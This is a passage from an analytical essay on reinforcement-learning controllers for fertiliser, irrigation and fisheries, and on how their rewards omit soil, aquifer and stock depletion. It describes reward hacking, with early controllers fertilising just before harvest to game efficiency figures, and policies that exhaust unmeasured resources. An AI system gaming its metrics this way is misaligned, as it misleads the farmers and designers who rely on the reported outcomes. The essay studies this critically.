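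The episode ends at harvest, and the simulator starts the next season with a new random amount of nitrogen, so the controller never has to grow a crop on soil it has depleted. On a real farm, the grain from ten such seasons would remove about 110 kg/ha more nitrogen than the farmer and the air had added, and leaching would increase the shortfall.

The original experiments by Wu and colleagues, on simulated maize in the United States, have the same omission. Wu and colleagues begin their paper by saying that nitrogen management is critical to soil fertility, but their reward has no term for the nitrogen left in the soil at harvest. In Iowa, one learned policy applied 240 kg/ha of nitrogen, and the plants took up 290 kg/ha. When the same amount was applied all at once, they took up 264 kg/ha. Wu and colleagues reported the slightly larger crop under the learned policy as an improvement. It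 may be one, since uptake includes nitrogen in the stalks and leaves, which can return to the soil if they stay on the field. The results don't include the soil's nitrogen reserve, so they can't show whether it is.

The relative-yield controller had a healthy balance, but little of that was due to its reward formula. Subtracting ten times each controller's fertiliser from its median yield gives 7,510 for the relative-yield controller and 7,650 for the one that mined the soil. The full formula would also subtract the unfertilised crop's yield from both. The gap is small enough to be noise, but it suggests that soil mining scores at least as well on this reward. More training might have made the relative-yield controller worse for the soil.

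No reward formula would fully remove the conflict between clean water and fertile soil. According to Fertilizers Europe, 15–20% of EU farmland cannot meet the surface water standard at current yields, because that would require a nitrogen use efficiency above 90%. Farming that land therefore means accepting a smaller harvest, dirtier water or poorer soil.

### Rewarding the balance itself

Compared with standard practice, the controller trained on the nitrogen balance used 30 kg/ha less fertiliser and roughly halved the surplus, but its yield was about 2% lower. It was also in the soil-mining range in 10 of the 39 test years, while the fixed schedule never was. The controller's median efficiency was 0.87 with about 210 kg/ha of nitrogen coming in, so a season in which the grain contained 4% more nitrogen than usual would raise its efficiency above 0.9.

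The reward also penalises near misses only lightly. A season with the leaching controller's median efficiency and surplus would score 0.74, compared with 0.87 for one with the medians of standard practice. The yield bonus is the large incentive, and it is added only when both targets are met. The balance controller's median reward was 0.99, just below the level that shows both targets were met, so it missed at least one target in at least half of its tests.

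Early versions of the controller met the targets on paper by holding back fertiliser for most of the season and then applying it just before harvest, which Baja and colleagues call "reward hacking". The leaching controller's figures show how this can work. Its grain contained about 170 kg/ha of nitrogen and its inputs came to about 160, so it was depleting the soil's nitrogen. If it had spread another 40 kg/ha on the day before harvest, the efficiency would have fallen to 0.85 and the surplus risen to 30, both within range. But the crop could not have used any of the extra fertiliser, and the next heavy rain might have washed it away. Baja and colleagues blocked this by discouraging any fertiliser after flowering, but the reward formula still doesn't distinguish between fertiliser the crop can use and fertiliser it can't.

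A more basic gap is that the surplus subtracts only the nitrogen removed in the grain, while the field also loses nitrogen through leaching and as gas. Subtracting these losses from the surplus gives a rough estimate of how much nitrogen the field gained or lost over the season, provided the straw stays on it. The next table shows this estimate for the balance controller in the main test and in the four others that Baja and colleagues ran, which changed either the nitrogen in the soil at sowing or the soil type.

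| Test | Efficiency | Surplus (kg/ha) | Leaching and gas losses (kg/ha) | Surplus minus losses (kg/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, 70 kg/ha at sowing | 0.87 | 27 | 43 | −15 |
| 5 kg/ha at sowing | 0.85 | 32 | 12 | +20 |
| 100 kg/ha at sowing | 0.87 | 29 | 73 | −44 |
| Clay soil | 0.88 | 25 | 0.4 | +24 |
| Sandy soil | 0.74 | 55 | 96 | −41 |

Efficiency is nearly the same in the first four rows, while the last column ranges from a gain of 24 kg/ha to a loss of 44. Efficiency looks most reassuring on sandy soil, where it is well below 0.9, yet the field loses about 41 kg/ha. These are again differences between medians. The controller also doesn't cause all of the losses, since Baja and colleagues note that much of the nitrogen in a rich soil leaches early in the season whatever anyone does. But a reward based on efficiency and surplus doesn't increase when the controller prevents such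 losses, unless the nitrogen it saves ends up in the grain.

The controller's decisions hardly changed with the soil. It applied a median total of 190 kg/ha in all five tests, whether the soil started with 5 kg/ha of nitrogen or 100. On sand it harvested 7.7 tonnes per hectare, against 8.5 for standard practice. The optimiser with known weather harvested 8.6 tonnes per hectare there with slightly less fertiliser and only 59 kg/ha of losses, so a much better policy existed. Baja and colleagues trained the controller on a single soil type and suggest training on many.

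Even these results depend on information that a farmer would not have. Every week the controller received the soil's nitrate and ammonium levels, the crop's total nitrogen uptake and the cumulative losses. Baja and colleagues say that measuring all of this weekly is infeasible. In *To Measure or Not* (2025), from the same group, the controller has to pay for the crop measurements it requests, which is closer to the choice a farmer faces.

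### The missing cost of each application

In *Learning Long-Term Crop Management Strategies with CyclesGym*, Turchetta, Corinzia and colleagues (2022) trained controllers to fertilise simulated maize in Pennsylvania. The reward was the value of the crop minus the price of the nitrogen, with no term for soil fertility. Their simulator can carry soil conditions over from year to year, and a policy trained on one year did worse when they ran it for five.

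Over a single year, the learned policy earned about $2,050 per hectare, against roughly $1,870 for two schedules based on expert advice. Turchetta and colleagues think the expert schedules probably earned less because they also follow environmental norms, which the reward left out. The learned policies typically used much more nitrogen than those schedules. The policy that Turchetta and colleagues plotted over five years also fertilised more often than most farmers would, sometimes in very small doses. Frequent small doses probably help the crop absorb more of the nitrogen, and the reward did not deduct the cost of the driver, fuel or tractor needed to apply them.

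Turchetta and colleagues then added a fixed charge for each application, from $10 to $50 per hectare, and trained new policies on single seasons. At $50, the policies fertilised less often and still earned more than the expert schedules. The best policy earned about $1,970 per hectare and received only the date and the amount of nitrogen already applied. A policy that also received crop, soil and weather readings earned $1,870. Turchetta and colleagues suspect that unusual readings led it to fertilise when it should not have.

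### Gaming or a badly chosen reward

The late fertilising in the early Dutch experiments is the clearest case of gaming here. The controllers applied fertiliser that did not benefit the crop but improved the efficiency and surplus figures, which made those figures misleading.

Frequent fertilisation in Pennsylvania was sensible under a reward that treated labour and tractor use as free, and the policy changed once Turchetta and colleagues added a cost for each trip. The profit controller also followed its formula. In the 2020 season of the Dutch tests, however, the balance controller made an ordinary mistake that lowered both the reward and the outcome. It had already applied 190 kg/ha of nitrogen when heavy rain at flowering stopped the wheat from taking it up.

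Soil mining under the leaching penalty is gaming only in the broad sense. It qualifies because Wu and colleagues listed soil fertility as one purpose of managing nitrogen. Farmers can face the same pressure. Baja and colleagues cite research on 2,300 Polish wheat farms with light soils, which generally had to mine the soil to stay profitable.

Designers are much less likely to notice soil mining than a missing tractor charge. Anyone who has worked on a farm can see that a schedule of constant small doses is impractical. A schedule that uses 140 kg/ha instead of 220, cuts leaching and reduces yield by only 6% looks like good management. The soil's decline would appear only in repeated soil tests, or in a simulator that made the controller farm the same field again the next year.

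## Training episodes that end before the damage appears

Every controller in the Dutch wheat tests started each episode on a new field. These resets affect what a controller learns even when every term in its reward is sensible. Training adds up rewards only until the last step of the episode, so whatever nitrogen is left in the soil, fish in the sea or roots on a fruit tree adds nothing to the total, even if it would have earned reward later. The best-scoring policy therefore turns as much of these as it can into reward before the episode ends.

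In some algorithms a single line of code has this effect. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates, for each action it could take, how much reward will follow. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ · (highest estimate for the next state)

Here r is the reward for the current step and γ is the discount factor. *A Comparative Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Crop Production Management* (Balderas, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a version in which the target for the last step of an episode is r alone. That is correct for a board game such as chess, where nothing follows checkmate, but a field is still there after harvest. Assigning zero value to everything after the episode also affects earlier steps. A week before the end, a kilogram of soil nitrogen is worth only what the crop can make of it in that week.

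### Discounting

Discounting also removes later outcomes from the objective, but gradually. With a daily γ of 0.99, a harvest 150 days away counts for 22% of its value, a harvest one year away for under 3%, and a harvest two years away for less than a tenth of 1%. This has the same effect on the objective as a 1% chance each day that the episode will end without warning. Designers often accept this discounting because training is steadier when the estimates depend on fewer future events.

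The effect of γ depends on the length of a step. A γ of 0.99 is equivalent to an annual interest rate of about 1% for a controller that sets an annual quota, 69% for one that acts weekly and 3,800% for one that acts daily. A daily controller needs a γ of about 0.99987 to value next year's harvest as a farmer with a 5% loan would.

Balderas and colleagues used common settings to train controllers on simulated maize in Florida, with daily steps and seasons of about 160 days. Their DQN had a γ of 0.99, and a second algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), had a γ of 1, which means no discounting. In the task that combined fertiliser with irrigation, the reward was 0.158 points per kilogram of grain at harvest, minus 0.79 points per kilogram of nitrogen on the day of application. Without discounting, a kilogram of nitrogen therefore has to add five kilograms of grain to offset its penalty.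 With a γ of 0.99, a kilogram applied 120 days before harvest has to add about seventeen.

The DQN scored higher than PPO on this task, although one would expect heavy discounting to hurt it. PPO scored higher on the two tasks with daily rewards, where discounting should matter less. The algorithms also differed in other ways, including the doses they could choose, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of γ. Still, it suggests that heavy discounting can be harmless within a single season. That doesn't extend to a stock that takes years to run down, because almost none of the loss enters the total.

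### Maize over one year and over five

Turchetta and colleagues tested how maize controllers perform when run for longer than their training episodes. Each week, a controller chose one of eleven nitrogen doses, from 0 to 150 kg/ha. Some controllers trained on one-year episodes and others on two-year or five-year episodes, all with weather drawn at random from 1980 to 2005 at the same Pennsylvania site. Turchetta and colleagues then ran the one-year policies for two and five years without resetting the soil. The table gives the average profit in dollars per hectare per year.

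| Policy | 1-year test | 2-year test | 5-year test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on episodes as long as the test | 2,050 | 2,030 | 2,030 |
| Trained on one-year episodes | 2,050 | 1,930 | 1,740 |
| Fixed schedule included with the simulator | 1,870 | 1,660 | 1,560 |
| Fixed schedule based on Pennsylvania advice | 1,860 | 1,650 | 1,570 |
| No fertiliser | 740 | 470 | 380 |

The bottom row shows how much the soil contributes. Maize without fertiliser earned $740 in the one-year test because the field already held nitrogen. The two-year average of $470 implies that it earned only about $200 in the second year. A field carries over water, nitrate left by the last crop, and nitrogen that dead roots and stalks release as they rot. In a one-year episode, the controller can use up this reserve without having to replace it.

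The same subtraction suggests that the one-year policy earned about $1,810 in its second year and $1,610 in each later year. The policies trained for five years averaged $2,030, so the short episodes reduced earnings by about $290 per hectare per year, or 14%.

The decline has at least two possible explanations. The one-year policy may have learned to use up the reserve, as its objective encourages, or it may have responded badly to poor soil, which it had rarely or never encountered in training. Turchetta and colleagues did not test which was responsible. One test would be to train a policy on one-year episodes that start with soil ranging from rich to exhausted, which would give it experience with poor soil without removing the incentive to deplete it.

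The decline is only weak evidence that the one-year policy was unusually hard on the soil. Earnings under both fixed schedules also fell by about $300 between the one-year and five-year tests, nearly the same drop as under the one-year policy, so the starting soil was probably richer than any of the three could maintain. Over five years, the one-year policy still earned at least $170 more than either schedule. The results don't include the nitrogen left after year five, and the five-year training didn't reward policies for leaving any.

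A second experiment trained a controller on much longer episodes, of 19 years. Each year the controller chose between maize and soybeans. It had no fertiliser, so it depended on soybeans to restore the soil's nitrogen. One version based its choices only on the crop history. At a new site, over 19 years of weather, this version averaged $1,240 per hectare, against $1,230 for a fixed rotation of two years of soybeans and one of maize. When Turchetta and colleagues extended the run to 36 years, it averaged $1,120 and the rotation $1,190. The first 19 years had the same weather in both tests, so this version must have averaged only about $990 in the last 17 years, while the rotation averaged about $1,150. Again, depletion is only one possible explanation, since this version was also given a longer crop history than any in its training.

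### When exhausting a stock is the best policy

Removing the end of the episode does not solve the problem if the objective still discounts heavily. Economists identified the same problem with human owners half a century ago. Clark (1973), in *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species*, considered an owner with no rivals, so competition with other boats could not explain overfishing. In a second article that year, quoted in the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007), Clark argued that such an owner "might actually prefer extermination to conservation".

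The reasoning treats fish in the water as an investment. A small stock with plenty of food grows at its maximum rate, r. The owner can leave a tonne of fish to grow at that rate, or sell it and earn interest at rate δ. If δ is higher than r, selling is always better, right down to the last fish. For a stock that follows the growth formula in the fishery example, and costs nothing to catch, the most profitable size to maintain is

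S* = (K/2) · (1 − δ/r)

where K is the carrying capacity. With no interest, the owner keeps the stock at half of K, which gives the maximum sustainable yield. Blue whales were Clark's example, and Struben, in *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*, puts their maximum growth at about 10% a year. At 5% interest the owner would keep a quarter of K, and at 10% none.

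Sources differ on how high the interest rate δ must be for extinction to follow. Struben quotes Clark as putting the threshold at twice the maximum growth rate r, while Cropper (1988), in *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources*, puts it at r. The difference probably comes from the cost of fishing. If fish become harder to catch as they become scarcer, a larger stock also lowers that cost, which can add as much as another r to the return on leaving fish alone. An interest rate above 2r exceeds the combined return from growth and lower costs.

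Clark's result also holds only if the last fish are worth catching. *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction* (Sinn, 1982) explains that this is unlikely for fish scattered across an ocean, because the catch per fisher falls towards zero as the fish disappear. It is more plausible for fish that gather in dense schools, such as the Peruvian anchovy, where catches may stay high until the end. *Economics of overexploitation revisited* (Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn, 2007) examined four real fisheries, including the slow-growing orange roughy, and found that the most profitable stock was larger than the one that gives the maximum sustainable yield. With fish that abundant, boats needed 20–30% less effort to land the same catch or a slightly smaller one. A follow-up, *Maximum economic yield* (Grafton, Kompas and colleagues, 2010), also considered discount rates above the growth rate and still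 found profit and sustainability compatible under a wide range of conditions.

Cropper describes an exception that applies even at low interest rates. Some species die out once their numbers fall below a minimum viable population. If overfishing has left a stock only just above that minimum, rebuilding it takes so long that the owner makes more money by fishing it to extinction, provided that some fish are still profitable to catch below the minimum.

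A learned controller can have a stronger incentive to deplete a stock than any of these owners. In the fisheries that Grafton and colleagues studied, the cost of catching scarce fish protects them, but a reward that counts only tonnes of fish leaves that cost out. The controller's discount rate can also be far higher than any bank's. The fish stock in the example bay grows by at most 50% a year, so an objective with a weekly discount factor γ of 0.99, equivalent to a discount rate of 69% a year, favors emptying the bay however well the controller is trained.

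A discount rate that falls over time gives distant harvests more weight, but it also makes plans inconsistent over time, as *Optimal harvesting of fish stocks under a time-varying discount rate* discusses. A controller might plan heavy fishing now and a closure in five years, then use the same reasoning five years later to postpone the closure again.

### Longer episodes

Training on longer episodes is the obvious fix, and it worked for maize in Pennsylvania, but it takes a lot of computing. *WOFOSTGym* (Solow, Saisubramanian and Fern, 2025) presents a simulator that includes perennial crops, whose roots and stems survive the winter, so one year's mistakes affect the next. Simulating three years of a jujube orchard takes about two seconds. A million such episodes would take 23 days on one processor, and Solow and colleagues note that training can need millions. Thirty-year episodes, which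 are closer to the life of an orchard, would take ten times as long. Training in parallel reduces the wait but not the amount of computing.

Longer episodes are also harder to learn from. On one season of wheat, the standard algorithms that Solow and colleagues tried clearly beat a fixed schedule that alternated nitrogen and water. On three seasons of jujube, they couldn't match it. The crops differ in other ways too, so length may not be the only reason, but a designer who lengthens the episode could end up with a policy that does worse than a fixed schedule.

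Multi-year training is still unusual in 2026. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) ask whether language-model agents can manage "long-horizon" physical tasks, but score them over one wheat crop. In *AgriManager*, Gui, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning on three crop simulators. Only one of their eight test settings lasts longer than a season. It is a 19-year sequence of maize and soybeans with changing prices, in which the language model scored 1.07 and a conventional neural network 0.99, relative to a score of 1 for a scripted maize–soybean rotation. The reward was gross revenue, which excluded costs and the condition of the soil after year 19. *Robust Crop Planning under Uncertainty* (2025) goes further in one respect by modelling how each planting decision changes the soil for later crops.

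Even in a long episode, the last few years of the policy remain suspect. Designers can work around this by following only the early part of the policy. For example, they could train on twenty-year episodes, follow the policy for five years, and then train again from the field's current condition with another twenty years ahead.

### Putting a price on what is left

Instead of simulating the distant future, designers can pay the controller for the stock that remains at the end. The objective becomes

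Σ γ^t · r_t + γ^T · v · S_T

where S_T is the final stock and v is a price per unit. The corrected reward in the fishery example, which added each year's change in the stock to the catch, was a terminal value of this kind in disguise, because the yearly changes add up to the final stock minus the starting stock.

Choosing v is difficult. Suppose that fertiliser costs $1 per kilogram of nitrogen, and that half of the nitrate in the soil at harvest washes away over the winter. The rest replaces fertiliser that the farmer would otherwise buy in spring, so a kilogram left at harvest is worth 50 cents. Setting v to 50 cents is therefore about right, while setting it to zero gives the controller no reason to leave any nitrogen. A designer might reasonably choose $1, since that is what it costs to replace a kilogram, but the controller would then withhold nitrogen that the crop needs to save a reserve,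 half of which would wash away.

Valuing the final nitrogen stock at $1.20 per kilogram gives the controller a new proxy to exploit, because it can buy nitrogen for $1 per kilogram on the last day. A final dose of 150 kg/ha adds $30 per hectare to its score. The farmer has spent $150 per hectare on nitrogen that will be worth $75 in spring, and the other 75 kilograms are leaching towards the groundwater. The early Dutch controllers that fertilised just before harvest did much the same thing.

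A fixed value per tonne of remaining stock can also be right at one stock size and wrong at another. Cropper proves that the value of sustainable fishing falls to zero as a stock approaches its minimum viable population. A controller that left the stock just above that minimum would still receive credit for every tonne, even though sustainable fishing would be worth almost nothing. The correct terminal value for each possible final stock is the highest total reward obtainable from it. Calculating these values means solving the long-horizon problem that the designers were trying to avoid. They can estimate them from a limited number of long simulations, but the controller will then favour final conditions that the estimate overvalues.

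### Setting a minimum

Designers can set a minimum for the final stock instead of assigning a value to it. For example, they might require at least 100 kg/ha of nitrogen in the soil at the end of every episode. Nitrogen above the minimum still earns no reward, so the controller will tend to finish exactly at the minimum, which therefore has to be a level from which the designers would be content to start again. If the field is already below the minimum, the controller may have no policy that meets the requirement.

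The floor can also fail if designers enforce it only on average. The usual constraint, which Turchetta and colleagues describe, limits an expected total. A policy that ends half its runs with 130 kg/ha and half with 70 would satisfy an average of 100, although half the runs would end well below the floor. Their simulator can limit fertiliser, leaching and gas losses in this way, but its ready-made limits don't include a minimum for soil nitrogen.

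Penalties are another option, and experiments by Solow and colleagues suggest that they work more reliably when the controller alone determines the penalised quantity. A barley controller with strict limits on how much fertiliser and water it applied broke neither limit in 15 test seasons. A potato controller with a penalty of 10,000 points for nutrient runoff still caused some, even when it could observe both the rain and the fertiliser on the soil surface. Runoff depends on the weather as well as on the controller's choices. The nitrogen left in a field does too, so a penalty would probably reduce breaches of a soil floor without eliminating them.

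### Separating slow growth from fast control

The problem is extreme in greenhouses. If a climate controller acts every five minutes with a γ of 0.99, a reward one day away keeps less than 6% of its weight, and the crop may not be ready for months. A higher γ would not show which of the controller's many small adjustments mattered.

Engineers who apply optimal control to greenhouses often split the task in two, because air temperature, humidity and carbon dioxide respond within minutes or hours, while the crop gains weight over weeks. A slow calculation plans the whole season, assuming typical weather and air that reaches the planned conditions immediately. It also gives each day a price for growth, which is the amount an extra gram that day would add to the final profit. A fast controller then plans only a few hours ahead, weighing growth at that price against the cost of heating.

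For example, suppose the slow calculation values a gram of lettuce growth at 2 cents tonight. If an extra degree of heat would cost 3 cents per square metre and add one gram, the fast controller doesn't turn up the heating. It would if the gram were worth 4 cents. The fast controller doesn't need to simulate the harvest, because the price already accounts for it.

The price is therefore a terminal value that changes daily, and it can be wrong in the same ways. It depends on a crop model, a weather assumption and a forecast of what the lettuce will sell for. If the market price halves in the third week, the fast controller will keep burning gas for growth that no longer pays until somebody redoes the slow calculation. But a grower can notice that a price per gram looks too high, which is much harder to do with the weights of a neural network.

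Open-field farming similarly mixes slow and fast decisions, since farmers choose a crop once a year but choose the planting day by watching the weather. Turchetta and colleagues list this mixture of time scales as an open research question and suggest hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which one policy makes the slow decisions and another makes the fast ones. In their own experiments, each controller either chose crops or applied fertiliser, but not both.

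## Gains that vanish when more of the system is measured: irrigation and soil carbon

Running longer episodes and scoring the system's final state only help with damage that the simulator tracks. An irrigation controller could keep its field productive for decades and still drain the aquifer beneath it if neither the simulator nor the reward includes the aquifer. Its score can then improve because damage has moved from a measured part of the system to an unmeasured one.

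### A learned irrigation schedule

Saikai, Peake and Chenu (2023), in *Deep reinforcement learning for irrigation scheduling using high-dimensional sensor feedback*, trained a controller to water simulated wheat at Goondiwindi in subtropical Australia. Each day the controller receives nine numbers: the crop's growth stage, its leaf area, the water available to roots in each of five soil layers, and the season's rain and irrigation so far. A neural network turns these into probabilities for five amounts of water (0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 mm), and the controller picks an amount at random according to those probabilities. On day 240 of one simulated year, the probability of giving no water was 95%. Ten days later, when the soil was drier, it was 41%.

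Irrigation costs 60 Australian cents per millimetre on each hectare, and wheat sells for 25 cents a kilogram. The season's total reward per hectare is therefore

0.25 · yield − 0.60 · irrigation

with yield in kilograms and irrigation in millimetres. A millimetre of water pays for itself if it adds 2.4 kg of grain.

Saikai and colleagues trained the controller for 20,000 simulated seasons with weather from 1981–2010, then tested it on each year from 2011 to 2020. It made 2% to 17% more profit than a conventional rule that refilled the soil almost completely whenever available water fell below half of capacity. It also made at least 96% of the profit that the same algorithm made when trained on the test year alone. These comparisons measure only profit, so they don't show whether the controller used less water than the conventional rule.

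The reward includes grain and the cost of pumping. It omits the level of the river that supplies the water, the water that drains below the roots, and the salt and nitrogen that move with it. Every simulated crop received 350 kg/ha of nitrogen at sowing so that nitrogen would never limit growth, and the water supply was unlimited. Saikai and colleagues kept the problem simple to demonstrate the method, and they suggest giving the controller its remaining water budget as another input where supplies are limited.

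Salt is probably the slowest of the omitted costs. Crops take up irrigation water but leave most of its dissolved salt in the soil. The controller applied about 400 mm a year in the test seasons. If the water contained half a gram of salt per litre, that would add two tonnes of salt per hectare each year, and only drainage past the roots would remove it. Ignoring rain, the salt entering the soil eventually balances the salt leaving when

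salt concentration in drainage = salt concentration in irrigation · (irrigation / drainage)

The water leaving the root zone is five times as salty as the irrigation water when 80 mm drains, and twenty times as salty when 20 mm drains. A controller that saves water by cutting drainage can therefore make the soil saltier, although this can take years and a wet winter may flush some of the salt out.

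### What controllers do when a resource is free

Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, tested what happens when a reward leaves out a cost. They trained controllers to water and fertilise simulated maize with different versions of the reward

w₁ · yield − w₂ · nitrogen − w₃ · water − w₄ · leaching

where each w is a weight that the designer chooses. The table gives results for Florida, using the weather of a single year. The last column values every policy at normal prices.

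| Reward or baseline | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Irrigation (mm) | Nitrate leached (kg/ha) | Yield (kg/ha) | Profit ($/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida growers' guide | 360 | 394 | 213 | 10,772 | 984 |
| Profit | 200 | 120 | 36 | 10,852 | 1,425 |
| Profit if water were free | 200 | 732 | 59 | 11,244 | 813 |
| Profit if nitrogen were free | 19,920 | 108 | 6,205 | 10,865 | −14,000 |
| Includes a leaching penalty | 200 | 138 | 39 | 10,926 | 1,417 |

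When water was free, the controller used six times as much of it to grow 4% more grain. When nitrogen was free, it applied almost 20 tonnes per hectare, equivalent to the maximum daily dose on about 125 days. This produced 13 kg more grain than the ordinary profit reward did, and more than six tonnes of nitrate leached away. (A real crop would not survive that much fertiliser.) Tao and colleagues intended these as extreme cases, so the results misled nobody. But they are the clearest evidence that a learned controller will overuse a resource when its reward doesn't penalise that use, and a reward that omits an aquifer also treats its water as free.

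In the same experiment, the controller trained on ordinary profit faced no charge for leaching, yet it leached 83% less nitrate than following the growers' guide did. Wasted water and fertiliser cost money, so saving money also reduced pollution. Adding a leaching penalty didn't reduce leaching further. Omitting a harm from the reward may therefore matter little if that harm rises and falls with a cost the reward includes. Pumping costs protect an aquifer in the same way, but only weakly where water is cheap compared with the crop.

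### Recent controllers and field trials

Field trials usually report how much less water the controller applied. Ding and Du (2024), in *Optimizing Irrigation Efficiency using Deep Reinforcement Learning in the Field*, tested a controller called DRLIC on six almond trees after training it in a simulator built from two months of soil readings. The reward is negative when the soil is too wet or too dry; otherwise it is positive, and larger when the controller uses less water. Over 15 days, DRLIC used 9.5% less water than a common method that replaces the estimated water lost from the soil and leaves, and the trees stayed healthy. The trial was too short to measure the nut harvest or the salt in the soil, which builds up even more slowly.

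A review, *Integrated strategies for enhanced drought tolerance in tomato*, cites a 56-day field test in which another RL controller used 55% less water than manual irrigation. Savings like these depend heavily on how much water the baseline method wastes.

Low water use can also mean that the crop is too dry. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mímir*, compared controllers on field records from Michigan, Texas and Colorado using a broader cost:

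cost = w_W · irrigation + w_S · water stress + w_R · runoff + w_L · deep drainage

In Mímir, the controller built by Liu and colleagues, a language model proposes daily amounts of water, a soil-water simulator predicts their effects, and a fixed procedure picks the best of several candidates. Mímir used about half as much water as the growers had and had the lowest cost of the five methods tested. DRLIC used about a seventh as much water as Mímir but had the highest cost, nine times Mímir's. DRLIC would have ranked first if the methods had been compared on water use alone. The test replayed past conditions in a model, so it could not measure what the harvest would have been under any of the controllers.

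Mímir's cost function covers more of the field than DRLIC's reward, but it omits salt and counts all deep drainage as a loss. The controller also can't apply more water than it predicts the root zone will hold. This limit prevents waste, but growers on salty land sometimes overwater deliberately to flush out the salt, and under Mímir only rain could do that.

Other studies report yield per unit of water, which can improve while total water use rises. *Enhancing cotton irrigation with distributional actor–critic reinforcement learning* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports 13.6% more cotton than traditional practice and a 6.7% improvement in water use per kilogram. These figures imply that each hectare used about 6% more water. In a 2024 field experiment, the method raised yield by 12.9%.

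Xu and He (2025), in *NDRL*, trained a controller to manage water and nitrogen for simulated cotton in Xinjiang, China. The reward is based mainly on yield, with adjustments that encourage larger doses when the crop is short of water or nitrogen and smaller ones when it isn't. The controller incurs a heavy penalty if irrigation reaches 537 mm in a season. Yield was 4.7% higher than under the best alternative, and yield per unit of irrigation was 5–6% higher, so total irrigation fell by no more than about 1%. The limit stops the controller from using ever more water for small gains, but Xu and He took it from the control plots in a field experiment, and it doesn't indicate how much water the region can spare.

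### The irrigation efficiency paradox

Applying less water to a field may not leave more water in the river. Suppose a farm takes 1,000 megalitres (ML) a year from a river. Its crops consume 600 ML, meaning that it evaporates from the soil or from their leaves. The other 400 ML drains back to the river, where a town downstream uses it. A new controller then raises the share the crops consume from 60% to 75%.

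| | Before | Controller, same crops | Controller, more crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from the river (ML) | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Consumed by crops (ML) | 600 | 600 | 750 |
| Returned to the river (ML) | 400 | 200 | 250 |
| Irrigation efficiency | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Net loss to the river (ML) | 600 | 600 | 750 |

If the crops stay the same, the farm takes 20% less water from the river but also returns less, so the town gains nothing. If the farmer uses the "saved" 200 ML to irrigate more land, the town loses 150 ML. Measurements of the farm alone show the same improvement in efficiency in both cases.

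The loss can take longer to detect when the water comes from an aquifer. Suppose the farm pumps from an aquifer under ten square kilometres of land, and rain adds 550 ML a year. The aquifer has a net loss of 50 ML a year before the change and 200 ML a year after the farm expands. If a tenth of the aquifer's volume is water that can drain out, the water table now falls by 20 centimetres a year instead of five. Seasonal pumping and recharge can move it by more than that, so it may take several years to be sure of the trend.

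*The paradox of irrigation efficiency* (Grafton, Williams and colleagues, 2018) argues that efficient irrigation rarely makes more water available to others, although governments often subsidise it for that purpose. It recommends accounting for water across the whole basin and capping how much users extract. *Does efficient irrigation technology lead to reduced groundwater extraction?* (Pfeiffer and Lin, 2014) found that Kansas farmers pumped more groundwater after switching to more efficient sprinklers, partly because they changed what they grew.

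This evidence comes from human irrigators. A farmer who buys a controller can plant more land, which the controllers in the trials could not do because each managed a fixed area.

The other half of the paradox, where a saving is only a smaller return flow, may already be present in a trial of a learned system. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of water-saving irrigation decision using dynamic spatiotemporal graph neural networks*, used a neural network to forecast soil moisture and a search to choose the irrigation schedule. The search minimises

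λ₁ · irrigation − λ₂ · benefit to the crop

over the next seven days, where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights and the benefit stops increasing once the soil reaches its target moisture. On three farms in the US Midwest, they irrigated half of each site with this system and half on a fixed schedule. Over two seasons, the system applied 12–16% less water and harvested about 4% more.

On one maize site, the half under the fixed schedule received 485 mm of irrigation and the half under the new system received 425 mm. Useful rain added 168 mm to each half, and the crop consumed 548 mm, which left about 105 mm unused under the fixed schedule and 45 mm under the new system. If consumption was the same in both halves, the whole saving was water that would otherwise have drained away, run off or stayed in the soil. This is an inference, because Fang and colleagues give only one measured figure for consumption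 at each site. However, their search rejects any schedule that supplies less water than the crop is predicted to use, which makes savings from lower consumption unlikely. The results also need some caution because the reported soybean yields of over nine tonnes per hectare are about twice those of a good irrigated crop.

A smaller return flow saves water if that water would have gone somewhere it couldn't be reused, such as the sea or a salty aquifer. It can also reduce nitrate pollution and pumping costs, and leave more water in the river between the farm's intake and its drains. Reducing evaporation from bare wet soil or giving the crop less water to consume saves water wherever the farm is. The tomato review describes a three-year trial in which a machine-learning system supplied 80% of the crop's estimated water demand and saved about a third of the water without a significant loss of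 yield.

Legal limits can also produce real savings. Drysdale and Hendricks (2018), in *Adaptation to an irrigation water restriction imposed through local governance*, found that a pumping limit in one part of Kansas reduced farmers' water use by 26%, mostly because they applied less water per acre rather than irrigating fewer acres. The closest equivalent in a controller's reward is a charge for the water crops consume instead of the water the farm applies. That charge would not reward the first change in the table above and would penalise the second.

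### Why soil carbon takes years to measure

Even a designer who measures the right quantity may be unable to detect a change in soil carbon for years. Suppose a field holds 60 tonnes of carbon per hectare in its top 30 centimetres, and a new practice adds 0.3 tonnes a year. After five years, the soil has gained 1.5 tonnes, or 2.5%, but the carbon in soil cores taken a few metres apart might easily differ by 20%.

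If the standard deviation between cores is s and the true gain is d, the number of cores needed in each of two surveys is roughly

n = 2 · (2.8 · s / d)²

The 2.8 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level. With s at 12 tonnes per hectare, the numbers are:

| Years between surveys | True gain (t/ha) | Cores in each survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 25,000 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1,000 |
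| 10 | 3.0 | 250 |
| 20 | 6.0 | 63 |

A farmer who takes 30 cores per survey would have to wait about 29 years. Returning to almost the same spots reduces the number of cores needed, because a spot that was rich in carbon last time is probably still rich. If the two readings at each spot have a correlation of 0.8, the surveys need only a fifth as many cores, but a five-year test of one field still requires 200 cores per survey.

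With 30 new cores each year, the typical error in the measured change in carbon is about 3 tonnes per hectare, ten times what the good practice really adds in a year. A controller trained on annual readings would therefore be trained mostly on noise. Paying only for measured increases would make this worse, because unchanged fields would be credited with an average of 1.2 tonnes per hectare, four times the real gain.

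### Carbon that has only moved upward

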